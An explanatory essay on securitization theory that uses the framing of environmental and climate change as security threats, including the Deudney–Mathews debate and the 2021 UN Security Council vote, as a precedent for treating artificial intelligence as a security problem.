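# Climate, Cyber and Biodefense as Precedents for Framing AI as a Security Problem

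## What does it mean to treat a policy problem as a security problem?

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The term comes from international relations, where the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars including Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, developed the idea from the late 1980s. *Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) gave it its standard form. Other researchers have since applied it to subjects as different as HIV, drug trafficking and ethnic conflict.

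Over the past few decades, politicians, officials and soldiers have described climate change, computer networks and, after the anthrax letters of 2001, infectious disease as security problems. Governments now describe artificial intelligence in similar terms. It is too early to know how that will turn out, so the older fields are the best available guide. They need to be interpreted with care, because much of what accompanies a security label is not caused by it.

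### From a claim to an emergency

Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* proposes treating security as a speech act rather than a condition for analysts to assess. Calling a development a security problem is itself an action, as placing a bet or naming a ship is. The speaker claims a special right to use any means necessary to stop that development. The claim has force because the word "security" comes from the defense of a state's independence. Threats to that independence take priority because if a state loses it, all its other problems become irrelevant.

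Suppose a country buys most of its grain from one neighbour. For years the agriculture ministry treats this as a routine matter and argues with the treasury about storage and subsidies. Then relations worsen, and the prime minister tells parliament that the neighbour is about to halt shipments, that the nation will starve by spring, and that the government must be able to seize grain from farms, ration bread and keep the size of the reserves secret. The prime minister is the securitizing actor, and the nation is the referent object, the thing presented as threatened. The halt in shipments is the existential threat, and the seizures, rationing and secrecy are the exceptional measures.

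So far the prime minister has only made a securitizing move, an attempt to have grain treated as a security problem. Whether it succeeds depends on how its audience, Parliament, responds. If Parliament grants the powers, farmers open their barns, and newspapers stop printing figures for the reserves, then grain has left ordinary politics. Even if the prime minister has repeatedly said "survival", the move has failed if Parliament sends the bill to a committee and asks for cost estimates.

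The 1998 book gives two standards for when a move counts as a success. The stricter one, quoted in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009), is that the argument must make an audience "tolerate violations of rules that would otherwise have to be obeyed". *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) points to a passage with an easier standard, in which the claim needs only enough resonance to make it possible to justify emergency measures, whether or not anyone takes them.

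Wæver's own example of the security label failing is the collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades they had treated unwanted social change as a threat to the survival of the system, and this had worked, with the help of a friendly country's tanks when necessary. In earlier crises the party would sacrifice its old leader, and a new one would call for order and win back the loyalty of the ruling circle. In 1989 nobody wanted to take on that role. Economic failure had weakened these governments, but Wæver doubts that it explains why they fell so suddenly, since they had long lacked public legitimacy. In 1989 they lost support within the elite, the small audience whose acceptance of the label mattered.

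### What the label does not tell you

Most political issues are not security issues. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place public issues on a spectrum. At one end are nonpoliticized issues, which the state leaves alone and nobody debates. Politicized issues, further along, require public decisions and public money, and people argue about both. At the far end are securitized issues, which officials handle quickly, with less debate, and may break the usual rules to address. Hansen and Nissenbaum object that the "nonpoliticized" end is nearly empty, since governments regulate almost everything somehow. They would reserve the term for issues that specialists settle by technical rules while politicians and the press pay little attention. This fits the grain case better, because the state was already regulating grain and few people cared.

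Militarization is the transfer of tasks, budgets or authority to armed forces. Grain policy is militarized if the army takes over the granaries, but if agriculture officials run the rationing under emergency powers, the policy is securitized and still in civilian hands. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or nearer than the evidence supports. A prime minister with no good reason to expect an embargo and one with excellent intelligence can make the same securitizing move, but only the first is inflating a threat.

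A government can securitize an issue whether or not the danger is real. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), the term means only that people were persuaded to see the issue as a security threat. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons ready for use, but inspectors afterwards found no stockpiles. Real dangers can also go without the label. Heatwaves kill people in the Netherlands, yet *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (Mees and Surian, 2023) found that the country's policy documents used security language for water but hardly ever for heat.

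### Threats and risks

A government can warn of a danger without naming an enemy or a date for disaster. A calmer prime minister might have told parliament that the country depends on a single grain supplier, that harvests can fail and ports can close, and that it would be prudent to buy from four countries and store a year's grain. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that such a speech belongs to a separate kind of politics with its own logic. He defined a threat as a direct cause of harm and a risk as a condition that makes harm possible.

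Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, adapting a scheme by Mark Rhinard and colleagues, set the two beside ordinary politics roughly as follows.

| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Something will directly destroy what we value | Conditions exist that could lead to harm | We can measure the matter and adjust it |
| Aim | Defend against an outside danger | Govern better and build resilience | Get the most benefit by trading one good against another |
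| What it justifies | Secrecy and action without the usual limits | Precaution and safety margins | Compromise |

Mees and Surian list signs that distinguish threat framings from risk framings in a document. Threat framings feature words like "urgent", "survival" and "emergency", along with soldiers, police, surveillance tools and civil defence budgets. Risk framings feature probability and resilience, and the work goes to risk scientists, insurers and risk modellers.

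Scholars disagree about whether risk-based framing is securitization at all. Corry says it is not, while Thomas Diez and colleagues, whom Mees and Surian follow, treat both framings as degrees of the same thing. The disagreement greatly affects how many cases count as securitization, because on Corry's view a field can fill up with warnings, regulators and safety margins without ever having been securitized. Calling both "framing" leaves the dispute open. Risk-based framing is also more harmful than the table makes it look. Emergency powers can end when an embargo does, but a risk never quite goes away, and Diez and colleagues describe the result as a milder emergency with no end date.

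### Larger than a state, and back to ordinary politics

In the grain case, the thing under threat is a nation, and the Copenhagen School has mostly studied threats to nations. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) explain that this is because states and similar groups find it easy to cast one another as threats, while claims made on behalf of something larger have trouble finding an audience. Humanity, for example, has no parliament that could grant emergency powers. Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the thing threatened is larger than a state, in the extreme case humanity. Warnings that a nuclear war would end civilization have this form. A macrosecuritization can still bring many national securitizations under it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that these may work against the common purpose when states that need to coordinate treat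 each other as the danger.

Desecuritization moves an issue from emergency treatment back into ordinary politics. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call it the preferred "long-range option", which leaves room for a genuine emergency in the meantime. Wæver had put it more bluntly in 1995, asking for "less security, more politics". Drawing largely on the Cold War, he argued that those in power decide what counts as a security problem and can use the label to take control of any issue that troubles them. Using it protects the status quo, whether or not it deserves protection, and encourages defensive, state-run solutions even for problems of another kind. He thought the West German policy of détente showed an alternative. By accepting the East's existing borders and governments for the time being, Willy Brandt and his successors took away some of the excuses those governments had for treating every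 contact with the West as an attack.

Desecuritisation, or ceasing to treat an issue as a security threat, is harder to do than to recommend. Hansen observes in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) that nobody can announce that an issue is no longer a threat without talking about threats again. She finds that the literature uses the term in four different ways, including for détente, in which the parties stop using security language while the larger conflict continues. It can also mean that a new enemy replaces the old one, or that the parties resolve the underlying conflict and the issue becomes an ordinary subject of debate.

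An issue can also lose its security label because the people it concerns are no longer noticed. Hansen cites Megan MacKenzie's work on Sierra Leone after its civil war, where male former fighters received funding and attention as a security matter and female former fighters did not. This complicates a general preference for desecuritization, because the women avoided the emergency treatment but also went without the money that came with it.

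### Three quarrels with the theory

The concept of the audience has drawn the most criticism. Securitization depends on the audience's consent, but the 1998 book says little about who the audience is or how an observer would know that it had consented. Wæver has since agreed that the concept needs a better definition, and Balzacq and colleagues review attempts to improve it. Mark Salter divides the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. Paul Roe separates moral support from formal support, using Britain's decision to invade Iraq as his case. Tony Blair never won over public opinion, but Parliament's consent was enough to go to war. Balzacq and colleagues recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers somebody to act. For budgets and laws, this seems the most useful of the proposals, partly because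 legislatures keep records.

Nicole Jackson, writing on trafficking in Central Asia, suggested treating a change in policy as the sign that an audience has accepted a securitizing claim. Balzacq and colleagues reply that policies change by degrees, which makes this sign hard to read. A worse problem is that if a change in policy is the proof of securitization, then securitization changes policy by definition, and nobody can test whether it does. Hansen and Nissenbaum come close to this problem. The 1998 book had dismissed computer security as an attempt at securitization without wider effects, and they answer that it later succeeded, citing the new commissions, strategies and centres that governments set up. These are fair evidence of acceptance, but they cannot also be evidence of what acceptance leads to.

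Other critics think the Copenhagen School pays too much attention to speeches. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one. Three years later the theory also required the audience to agree. Stritzel (2007) argued that these are two theories, one in which the declaration itself makes something a security problem and one in which people with unequal power negotiate whether it is one. In earlier work on honour killings, Hansen argued that people in danger may have good reason to keep quiet, which leaves no speech to study. Thierry Balzacq responded by widening the definition to include images, metaphors, policy tools and emotions as well as words. That meets the objection, but makes it hard to say what the definition excludes.

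The last dispute is over routine practices. Christina Boswell points out that agencies may adopt security practices without political debate having authorized them. Roxanne Lynn Doty found private citizens patrolling the border between the United States and Mexico well before officials began making speeches about it. Hansen replies that some routines rest on consent that audiences gave so often in the past that nobody needs to ask for it now. Where there was no such consent, she says, somebody can publicize the practice, and the politicians responsible must then defend it or restrain it. The first claim is too convenient, since one can assume past consent for almost anything. The second is better because it could turn out false, if a practice became public and continued without any politician ever answering for it.

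### Five measures, and a problem of inference

Mees and Surian looked for securitization in the words of Dutch policy, in the actors who received responsibility, and in the tools those actors were given, including budgets. To find out what a framing does, one has to separate the words from the results. Five results cover most of what supporters of a security framing hope for and what its critics fear: money, action, secrecy, the research agenda and civilian control.

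Money means funds that a legislature appropriated and an agency spent, compared with the trend before the framing took hold. Announcements and renamed programmes don't count. Action needs separate evidence, because governments can spend heavily and change very little. That evidence could include a law in force, an enforced rule or stockpiled vaccine, but the best evidence is a fall in the harm itself.

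Secrecy shows up in classification rules, closed hearings, exemptions from freedom-of-information law and findings that scientists are not allowed to publish. It can also prolong itself because, as Hansen notes, a public that lacks the information may be unable to campaign for an issue's return to ordinary politics. The research agenda is what scientists work on and who pays them for it. The obvious evidence is grants by topic, along with the lines of work that researchers gave up to pursue funding.

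Civilian control means that civilian agencies, legislatures and courts hold authority, rather than military or intelligence bodies. It depends on who controls the budget, who gives the orders and who can refuse. A general can give speeches about a subject without having authority over it. A high reading on any of the five measures is not good or bad in itself, because money can go to the wrong thing and some details about dangerous germs are better kept secret.

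It is hard to tell how much of a policy response is due to the security framing and how much to events. If the neighbour really does stop the grain ships, parliament will probably vote emergency money even if the prime minister has never used the word "security". Dutch flood policy is a real example of this difficulty. In the years after the rivers flooded in 1993 and 1995, the state created a second Delta committee, a Delta law, a commissioner and a fund of about €1.25 billion a year until 2032. But the Dutch had regarded flooding as a matter of national security long before then, so either the framing or the floods may explain the spending. Heat and drought were described in security terms much less and received much weaker institutions, but this may be because the Dutch have been building institutions against water for generations and have no such history with heat.

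The order of events helps somewhat in separating the effect of security language from the effect of a disaster. American warnings of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in the 1990s came before any such disaster, so early spending is hard to attribute to one. With the anthrax letters, the attack and the security language came almost together, which makes their effects harder to separate. Even a clear sequence can mislead, because officials may choose security language for programmes they already meant to fund.

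How a government responds to a problem is often better evidence of a security framing's effect than how much it spends. An outbreak of disease can explain why spending rises, but not why the money goes to a defence laboratory when local health departments also need it, or why the results are secret. The security framing may explain those choices, but so may the influence the laboratory had before the outbreak.

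## Why did scholars argue over calling environmental harm a security threat?

Environmental security is the idea that pollution, the loss of soil and forests, and a changing climate are among the dangers a state must protect its people from. American writers had proposed it since the 1970s, and it became prominent around 1989, when the Cold War was ending and the ozone hole, drought and deforestation were in the news. Geoffrey and David Dabelko surveyed the dispute that followed in *Environmental Security* (1995) and found that most critics cared about the environment as much as supporters did, but disagreed with them about whether the word "security" would help.

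### The case for the link

In 1983 the political scientist Richard Ullman proposed defining a threat to national security as anything likely to lower a population's quality of life drastically "over a relatively brief span of time", or to narrow significantly the choices open to its government or citizens. The definition did not mention armies, and it covered oil embargoes and earthquakes. Its time limit probably excluded soil that erodes over forty years, so it left out much of what later writers wanted to include. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The New Security Thinking* (1998), Ullman later worried that if "national security" covered every serious danger, people would need another term for the danger from foreign armies.

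Jessica Tuchman Mathews, a former National Security Council official then at the World Resources Institute, made the best-known case for widening the meaning of security. In *Redefining Security*, Mathews (1989) pointed out that Americans had already broadened the concept in the 1970s to include international economics, once other countries' policies could hurt the American economy. She wanted to extend it similarly to resources, the environment and population. In her account, environmental decline only occasionally leads directly to conflict. More often it weakens the economy, which then destabilizes the government. Loggers in the Philippines held concessions of less than ten years, so they had no reason to replant forests that take at least thirty to mature. The country's closed forest shrank from 17 million hectares early in the century to 1.2 million. Mathews thought that policies like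 these, together with rapid population growth, contributed significantly to the economic decline that brought down Ferdinand Marcos.

Mathews proposed nonmilitary remedies. She wanted governments to stop producing ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, pay for family planning, and subtract the loss of forests and soil from their national accounts. She also wanted the United States to increase its output per unit of energy by about 3 percent a year. None of this requires secrecy or emergency powers. In the Copenhagen School's terms, Mathews wanted the environment to get the priority of a security issue without the exceptional measures.

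American politicians had already used national security to give domestic policies priority. The Dabelkos recall that Dwight Eisenhower justified the interstate highways as a defence need, and that Congress paid for schooling through the National Defense Education Act of 1958. Some environmentalists also hoped to shift money from military budgets to environmental work.

The Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon wanted a narrower claim that he could test. He largely avoided the word "security", which he agreed was often used to get attention, and studied violence because it is easier to define and measure. *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (Homer-Dixon 1994) reported on a three-year project with thirty researchers from ten countries. The project's central concept, environmental scarcity, has three sources. Damage to a resource reduces the total supply, population growth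 leaves less for each person, and unequal distribution gives some groups much more than others.

The three combined in the Senegal River valley, on the border between Senegal and Mauritania. Food shortages and drought in the 1970s led the region's governments to plan dams for irrigation and power. Land along the river became more valuable, and Mauritania's elite, mainly white Moors, rewrote the property law so that black Mauritanians lost their rights to farm, herd and fish there. In 1989 the killing of some Senegalese farmers set off ethnic violence in which several hundred people died. Mauritania then declared the black residents of the riverbank to be Senegalese and expelled about 70,000 people. Homer-Dixon called this pattern "resource capture". He found another pattern in the Philippines, where poor people who cannot get good land move to steep hillsides. Their farming ruins the soil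 there, and insurgents find recruits.

The project found little evidence that shortages of renewable resources cause wars between states. It found much more evidence that they cause violence within states, either ethnic clashes after people migrate or rebellions by the impoverished. Homer-Dixon also expected climate change to matter less in the coming decades than the loss of land, water, forests and fish. His boldest forecast was that environmental pressures might break up China, which has not happened. Under the theory, societies with enough ingenuity can adapt. That could explain why China held together, but such a broad exception makes the theory hard to test.

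### Deudney's objections

In *The Case against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security* (1990), the international relations scholar Daniel Deudney argued against treating environmental harm as a security threat, partly because it differs from violence. Pollution is nearly always a side effect of activities such as farming or manufacturing, whereas armies plan their attacks. Polluters and their victims often live in the same country, and much of the damage crosses borders. Deudney also wrote that disease and accidents kill people but are not thought of as security threats, and that the term would lose its use if it covered every cause of harm.

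Governments now routinely call epidemics security threats, so his example is out of date. *Reading Old Magazines* (2009), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, objects that he simply assumed that defining security around organized violence would always serve states best. The Dabelkos add that his argument works better against "national security" than against broader ideas of human or global security. The differences he listed are real, but the sea could submerge a country like the Maldives without anyone intending it. By the Copenhagen School's test of survival, that is as much an existential threat as an invasion. The difference in origin matters only if it means that the usual security institutions can't help.

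Deudney thought that calling environmental harm a security threat did mean bringing in the military. Military organizations are secretive and centralized, and they train people to kill and destroy. Repairing the environment involves nearly everybody, because it means changing how people build houses, grow food and get rid of waste. This is a convincing argument against putting soldiers in charge, but a weaker one against using their resources. In 1993 the American intelligence agencies set up a task force to find data they could declassify for environmental scientists. A 2008 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in Hough's *Securitizing the Environment in Human Terms* (2026), found that armed forces can get many people to a natural disaster quickly, but at high cost and with poor coordination with aid agencies. A security label also does not have to involve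 the army. Dutch flood policy has long been labeled a security matter, yet civilian engineers do most of the work.

The Dutch case also counts against Deudney's claim that the emotions of national security do not last. He expected alarm to alternate with sleepiness and to produce bad crash programmes. His example was the energy crisis of the 1970s, which led the United States to adopt a tangle of price controls and a synthetic fuels programme he considered a white elephant. But the Cold War kept Americans paying for defence for four decades, and the highways outlasted the scare that helped to justify them. Urgency seems to last when it produces an institution with a budget before the public loses interest. It is unclear whether environmental security did so. Richard Matthew, defending the field in a 2002 review, called it a political boon for the environmental movement, which could mean more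 attention without more money.

Deudney's argument about nationalism was stronger. Patriotic feeling needs a "them", but in environmental matters, as he put it, "we" are the enemy. Americans who saw pollution as a national threat might come to resent deforestation in Brazil more than their own, which would make agreements harder to reach. CNAS replied that after the Iraq war hardly anyone wanted to invade a country over its forests. That answers his most extreme scenario, but resentment could still stall negotiations without any prospect of invasion.

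Deudney's last premise was that environmental harm seldom causes war. He argued that states can buy what they once had to conquer, that industry can find substitutes for most materials, and that people ruined by an environmental disaster are in no position to attack anyone. Rivers are the usual counterexample, but he argued that dams leave each side vulnerable to the other because they are expensive and easy to destroy. Angola, Botswana and Namibia have indeed managed the Okavango River through a joint commission since 1994. Lesotho fits his argument less well. South Africa negotiated for thirty years to get water from Lesotho's mountains, then gave decisive support to a coup there in 1986 and had a water agreement within months. Homer-Dixon, who describes the case, accepts that Lesotho's shelter for anti-apartheid guerrillas was a key motive and thinks that water was another.

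Deudney and Homer-Dixon largely agreed about wars between states. Homer-Dixon reviewed twelve twentieth-century conflicts over resources and found only two that involved neither oil nor minerals. One was the "Cod War" between Britain and Iceland, which involved hardly any violence. So the best reply to Deudney's premise is that it is true but leaves out civil war. CNAS disputed Deudney's point about substitutes with the example of indium, a metal used in electronics, but granted that nobody was likely to fight over indium mines.

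CNAS concluded that Mathews had won the argument, because Congress and the Defense Department had come to count the environment as part of national security. That shows only that officials accepted the label. Deudney never denied that they might, but said that doing so would cause harm.

### The ozone layer

In 1995, Marc Levy, a political scientist at Princeton, asked what calling environmental harm a security threat added. He thought most environmental problems threatened nothing vital to the United States, according to *A Greening of National Security?*, a Wilson Quarterly summary of his article. Acid rain, for instance, harmed trees and sport fishing. Ozone depletion and catastrophic warming came closest to being direct threats, but he thought calling them security problems would not change the analysis or the remedy. It might even hinder a response, because public alarm draws attention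 to the costs of acting as well as to the danger.

Levy used the response to ozone loss as evidence. Chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer of the upper atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists announced a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the chemicals. Levy suggested that the American response had been so effective partly because officials treated ozone loss as a "public health and chemical hazard problem". Few policies with a security label have led to as much action. Countries have since stopped making nearly all of these chemicals, and the ozone layer is recovering.

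In a separate article on ecological security, Hough counts ozone depletion among the clearest threats to human security because it endangered people through skin cancer and cataracts. The two readings are more similar than they seem, since both say that people acted to protect their health. Applying the term "human security" afterwards does not show that anyone needed it in 1987.

The comparison between ozone and climate change has limits, however. Few companies made chlorofluorocarbons, and they could develop substitutes, while nearly every part of an economy burns fossil fuel. Mathews doubted that governments would have reached the ozone agreement so quickly, or perhaps at all, without the producers' cooperation. She also admired a clause that let a third of the parties reconvene the scientific experts when new evidence came in. These features may explain the agreement's success better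 than the absence of a security label. The agreement shows that governments can act fast on a global danger without calling it a security threat, but it doesn't show whether that label would have spoiled the negotiations.

### Whose security?

Jon Barnett thought the whole debate served the interests of rich countries. In *Destabilizing the environment–conflict thesis*, Barnett (2000) argued that writers assumed people in poor countries would turn to violence when resources ran short, but rarely assumed the same of people in rich ones. They wrote a great deal about water wars in the Middle East and little about central and southern Africa, where water was at least as scarce but the great powers had less at stake. They worried about population growth in India, which had 16 percent of the world's people and produced around 4 percent of its greenhouse gases, while the United States produced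 24 percent with under 5 percent of the people. In Barnett's view, the thesis let rich states present damage they had largely caused as a foreign danger, and gave their armed forces a reason to prepare for it.

Homer-Dixon fits this description only in part. In letters exchanged with Levy (1995/96), he called an exclusive focus on American security parochial and said he studied these conflicts mainly for their effects on the countries where they occurred. Barnett considered the Toronto research the most thoughtful of its kind and noted that it supported debt relief and other aid. But Homer-Dixon also warned in his 1994 article that authoritarian regimes under environmental stress could threaten the military and economic interests of rich countries, which is the worry Barnett had in mind.

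Poor countries have used security language too. The president of the Maldives held a cabinet meeting underwater to publicize the rising sea. *Is Climate Change a National Security Issue?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that others preferred to treat climate change as a development issue, which could bring them compensation and aid. Some states also distrusted moves to take it to the UN Security Council, where five powers hold vetoes. Barnett's charge therefore applies better to warnings about violence in poor countries than to warnings that a country may disappear, and even the warnings about violence may be true despite being convenient for powerful states.

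### Does a changing climate cause war?

Researchers disagreed about which places to study. Homer-Dixon had picked cases where scarcity and violence seemed to occur together. Levy objected that Homer-Dixon should have compared societies with similar environmental problems but different amounts of conflict. Homer-Dixon answered that in a new field it made sense to start where a link seemed likely and trace how it worked. He added that he had since included Indonesia as a case without the expected violence. Barnett wanted more cases like Indonesia, to learn why people under pressure so often don't fight. In *Sampling Bias in Climate–Conflict Research* (2018), Adams, Ide, Barnett and colleagues found that researchers still tended to choose countries that already had conflicts or were convenient to study, rather than those most exposed to climate change.

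Statistical studies can cover many more countries. Hough cites two by Solomon Hsiang and colleagues. The 2011 study linked El Niño, a warm Pacific weather pattern, to roughly double the risk of conflict in the countries it affects. The 2013 study pooled many others and found that a one-standard-deviation shift in temperature or rainfall, a fairly ordinary departure from the local average, was associated with a median 14 percent rise in conflict between groups. Buhaug, Nordkvelle, Bernauer and colleagues (2014) replied in *One Effect to Rule Them All?* that the pooled studies measured different kinds of weather and violence, and that the evidence did not support a general effect.

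Mach, Kraan, Adger and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict*, tried to find out what the two camps could agree on. They interviewed eleven experts individually, including Buhaug and one of Hsiang's co-authors, then brought them together to discuss their answers. All agreed that climate had affected organized armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates of its share ranged from 3 to 20 percent of conflict risk over the past century. They judged poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence to be much more important. They put the chance that climate would substantially increase the risk of conflict in the future at about 13 percent with 2°C of warming and 26 percent with 4°C. These figures are informed opinions rather than measurements, and the experts were least sure about how climate affects conflict, but the findings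 are harder to dismiss than either side's regressions because the panel included people from both sides.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reached a similar conclusion in 2022. It had high confidence that climate has a weak influence on conflict compared with social and economic causes, and medium confidence that extreme weather, especially drought, will increasingly affect violence within states as warming continues. Climate change can therefore make some civil wars more likely, but the deaths it causes through heat, hunger and floods are a stronger reason to act.

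Syria is the case that people cite most often. In *Climate Change in the Fertile Crescent and Implications of the Recent Syrian Drought*, Kelley, Mohtadi, Cane and colleagues (2015) argued that human influence on the climate had made a drought as severe as that of 2007 to 2010 two to three times more likely, that the drought ruined farms and drove as many as 1.5 million people towards the cities, and that their arrival added to the unrest that became a civil war in 2011. Selby, Dahi, Fröhlich and colleagues (2017) disputed all three claims in *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War Revisited*. They found no clear evidence that climate change had contributed to the drought, judged that the migration was much smaller than the usual figure, and found no good evidence that the migrants had helped to start the uprising. Kelley and colleagues responded that they had called the drought a contributing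 factor, not the cause. They also place much of the blame on the Syrian government, whose farm policies had used up the groundwater before the rains failed.

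## Did the security framing of climate change bring money or action?

Governments had to decide whether to treat climate change as a security problem while scholars disagreed about whether warming causes wars. The longest debate was in the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorize the use of force. In the United States, the armed forces began describing climate change as a security problem, and a later administration made them stop.

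### Fourteen years in the Security Council

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a resolution. At Britain's request, it held its first debate on climate change on 17 April 2007. Two large blocs of developing countries, the Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77, wrote beforehand to object that the matter belonged to other UN bodies, such as the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. Not all their members agreed. *Climatizing the UN Security Council* (Maertens, 2021) quotes Tuvalu's delegate, who spoke of "a chemical war of immense proportions", with chimney stacks and exhaust pipes as the weapons.

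Germany sought a formal Security Council statement on climate change in July 2011. The Council agreed to one only during the debate, after the American ambassador, Susan Rice, said that failing to do so would be "pathetic". The statement said that climate change might, in the long run, aggravate some existing threats to peace. It also said that the Secretary-General's reports should cover the security effects of climate change where these were driving a conflict. *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2021), by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, explains that little came of this for years, partly because the UN had no staff to do the reporting.

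Supporters then tried to get around the opposition by holding informal meetings, which need no consensus, and adding climate to resolutions on particular countries. In March 2017 Council members visited the Lake Chad region, where Niger's president told them that the Islamist group Boko Haram would not have taken root if the lake had not shrunk. Soon afterwards the Council adopted resolution 2349, which recognized that climate change was helping to destabilize the region and called for governments and the UN to assess the risks. Diplomats reused this wording for Somalia, Mali, Sudan and other African cases, and in 2021 for Cyprus and Iraq.

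They also built some machinery. In 2018 three UN bodies set up the Climate Security Mechanism, a small team that advises the rest of the organization and lives on voluntary contributions. In 2020 Germany and nine other members drafted a resolution that would have created a special representative for climate and security, placed advisers in UN missions and required a report every two years. They shelved it because the United States, then under Donald Trump, was going to veto it, as Hardt (2021) recounts in *The United Nations Security Council at the Forefront of (Climate) Change?*

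The ten countries set up an expert group instead. China and Russia objected even to that, so the ten agreed to call it a group "of Members of the Security Council" to show that it was not an organ of the Council. It first met in November 2020, to discuss Somalia. Russia attended as an observer and stayed away from the next two meetings.

### The vote of December 2021

Ireland and Niger brought a milder draft resolution to a vote in the UN Security Council on 13 December 2021. According to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2022), the draft asked the Secretary-General for one report within two years, encouraged UN missions to take on climate security staff where appropriate, and asked the UN to make climate risk a central part of its work on preventing conflict. Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) called it "a relatively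 modest text", and 113 countries sponsored it. Twelve Council members voted for it, China abstained, India voted against it, and Russia vetoed it.

In the official record of the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021), Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, objected that talk of climate distracted the Council from the real causes of conflict, which he said included Western colonialism and military intervention. He doubted that peacekeepers could judge the effects of climate change after a short training course. His main fear was that, because the whole world feels climate change, anyone could use it as a pretext to put a disliked country on the Council's agenda.

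India's ambassador, T.S. Tirumurti, asked what the Security Council could do that countries could not already do under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, where nearly all of them negotiate by consensus. He answered that it could make decisions without most developing countries. He pointed out that many Council members had done the most to cause climate change, and he asked rich countries for $1 trillion in climate finance. In 2019, India's delegate had warned more theoretically that security thinking "brings the wrong actors to the table" and produces military responses to problems that need non-military ones.

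China's ambassador used the scholars' term when he said that governments should avoid the "securitization" of climate issues, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*. He said the draft might give developed countries new excuses to escape their responsibilities, but he was willing to keep discussing climate country by country. Kenya voted for the draft but did not sponsor it. Its ambassador wondered what the strongest supporters could promise in New York that they had been unable to promise a month earlier at the Glasgow climate talks.

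Russia's warning about pretexts does not fit a draft that asked for a report and some advisers, although a first resolution can lead to stronger ones. India's question is harder to answer, because nothing in the draft would have cut emissions or paid for a sea wall. Security Council Report, which favours a role for the Council, concedes that the Council is very unlikely to punish the biggest emitters, because several of them hold vetoes. At most, the draft could have made peacekeeping better informed. Niger replied that the Council had passed resolutions on COVID-19 even though the World Health Organization exists. This shows that the Council may take up such subjects, but not that its involvement helps.

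The vote also clearly illustrates the problem of the audience. More than half the world's governments accepted the claim that climate change is a security issue, but the resolution failed because the enabling audience, whose agreement was needed to act, was the Security Council, where Russia had a veto.

### Who wanted the label?

Arias (2022), in *Who Securitizes?*, used a machine-learning model to examine every speech on climate change at the UN General Assembly's annual meetings from 1970 to 2014. In a summary for Columbia SIPA, she reports that the five permanent members of the Security Council were 5.4 percentage points more likely than other states to treat climate as a matter of security. Small island states were 6.4 points less likely to do so, even though some of them might disappear under the sea. Security took up a little over 15 percent of the climate debate as a whole.

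Arias attributes this to institutional power. If an issue moves from the General Assembly to the Security Council, the permanent members gain control over it and nearly every other country loses its say. An island state might get more attention, but it also cares about aid, human rights and international law, and it would have no vote on any of them in the Council. The permanent members avoid pushing for the move because the Council's authority depends on other countries seeing it as legitimate. Tirumurti made much the same argument in his speech.

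The theory does not easily explain the behavior of the permanent members, who should all want the extra power. Russia vetoed a draft resolution in 2021, China resisted such a measure for years, and the United States blocked one in 2020. Arias suggests that the Council was protecting its legitimacy in 2021, but the draft had 113 sponsors, so vetoing it probably harmed the Council's legitimacy more than adopting it would have.

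The finding about islands also depends on what counts as securitizing. Arias notes that states often mention dangers such as rising seas without suggesting that the Council should deal with them. Outside those speeches, island governments did use the security agenda. According to Climate Diplomacy, Pacific island states were behind the request for a UN report on climate and security, published in 2009. Nauru also helped to found a group of countries that lobbies the Council on the issue. These governments seem to have wanted the Council's attention without giving it control over the issue.

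Arias thinks attention from the Council would have had some value. After the Council took up HIV/AIDS in 2000, funding rose dramatically, while Ebola, malaria and tuberculosis got much less. But the Council's involvement also reduced developing countries' influence, and its approach dropped the economic and human rights sides of the epidemic. The comparison suggests that the Council's attention helped raise money, but the price of HIV drugs collapsed in the same years and activists were campaigning hard for treatment, so it is hard to tell how much of the funding was due to the Council.

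### Climatization

Maertens thinks securitization, which would make climate policy a matter for soldiers and emergency powers, is the wrong way to look at what happened. She prefers "climatization", in which people come to see other fields, such as peacekeeping or migration, as part of climate policy and change how they work as a result. This process brings climate scientists and their methods into military work.

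She finds four signs of it in the Council. Climate keeps returning to the agenda, speakers say the Council has a duty to respond, climate experts address it, and the proposed remedies come from climate policy, such as early warning and adaptation. The World Meteorological Organization addressed the Council for the first time in 2019. Countries campaigning for a seat began advertising their interest in climate. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a country of about 110,000 people, credited its election to its views on climate. In 2020, a Russian delegate complained that climate change was "very trendy now".

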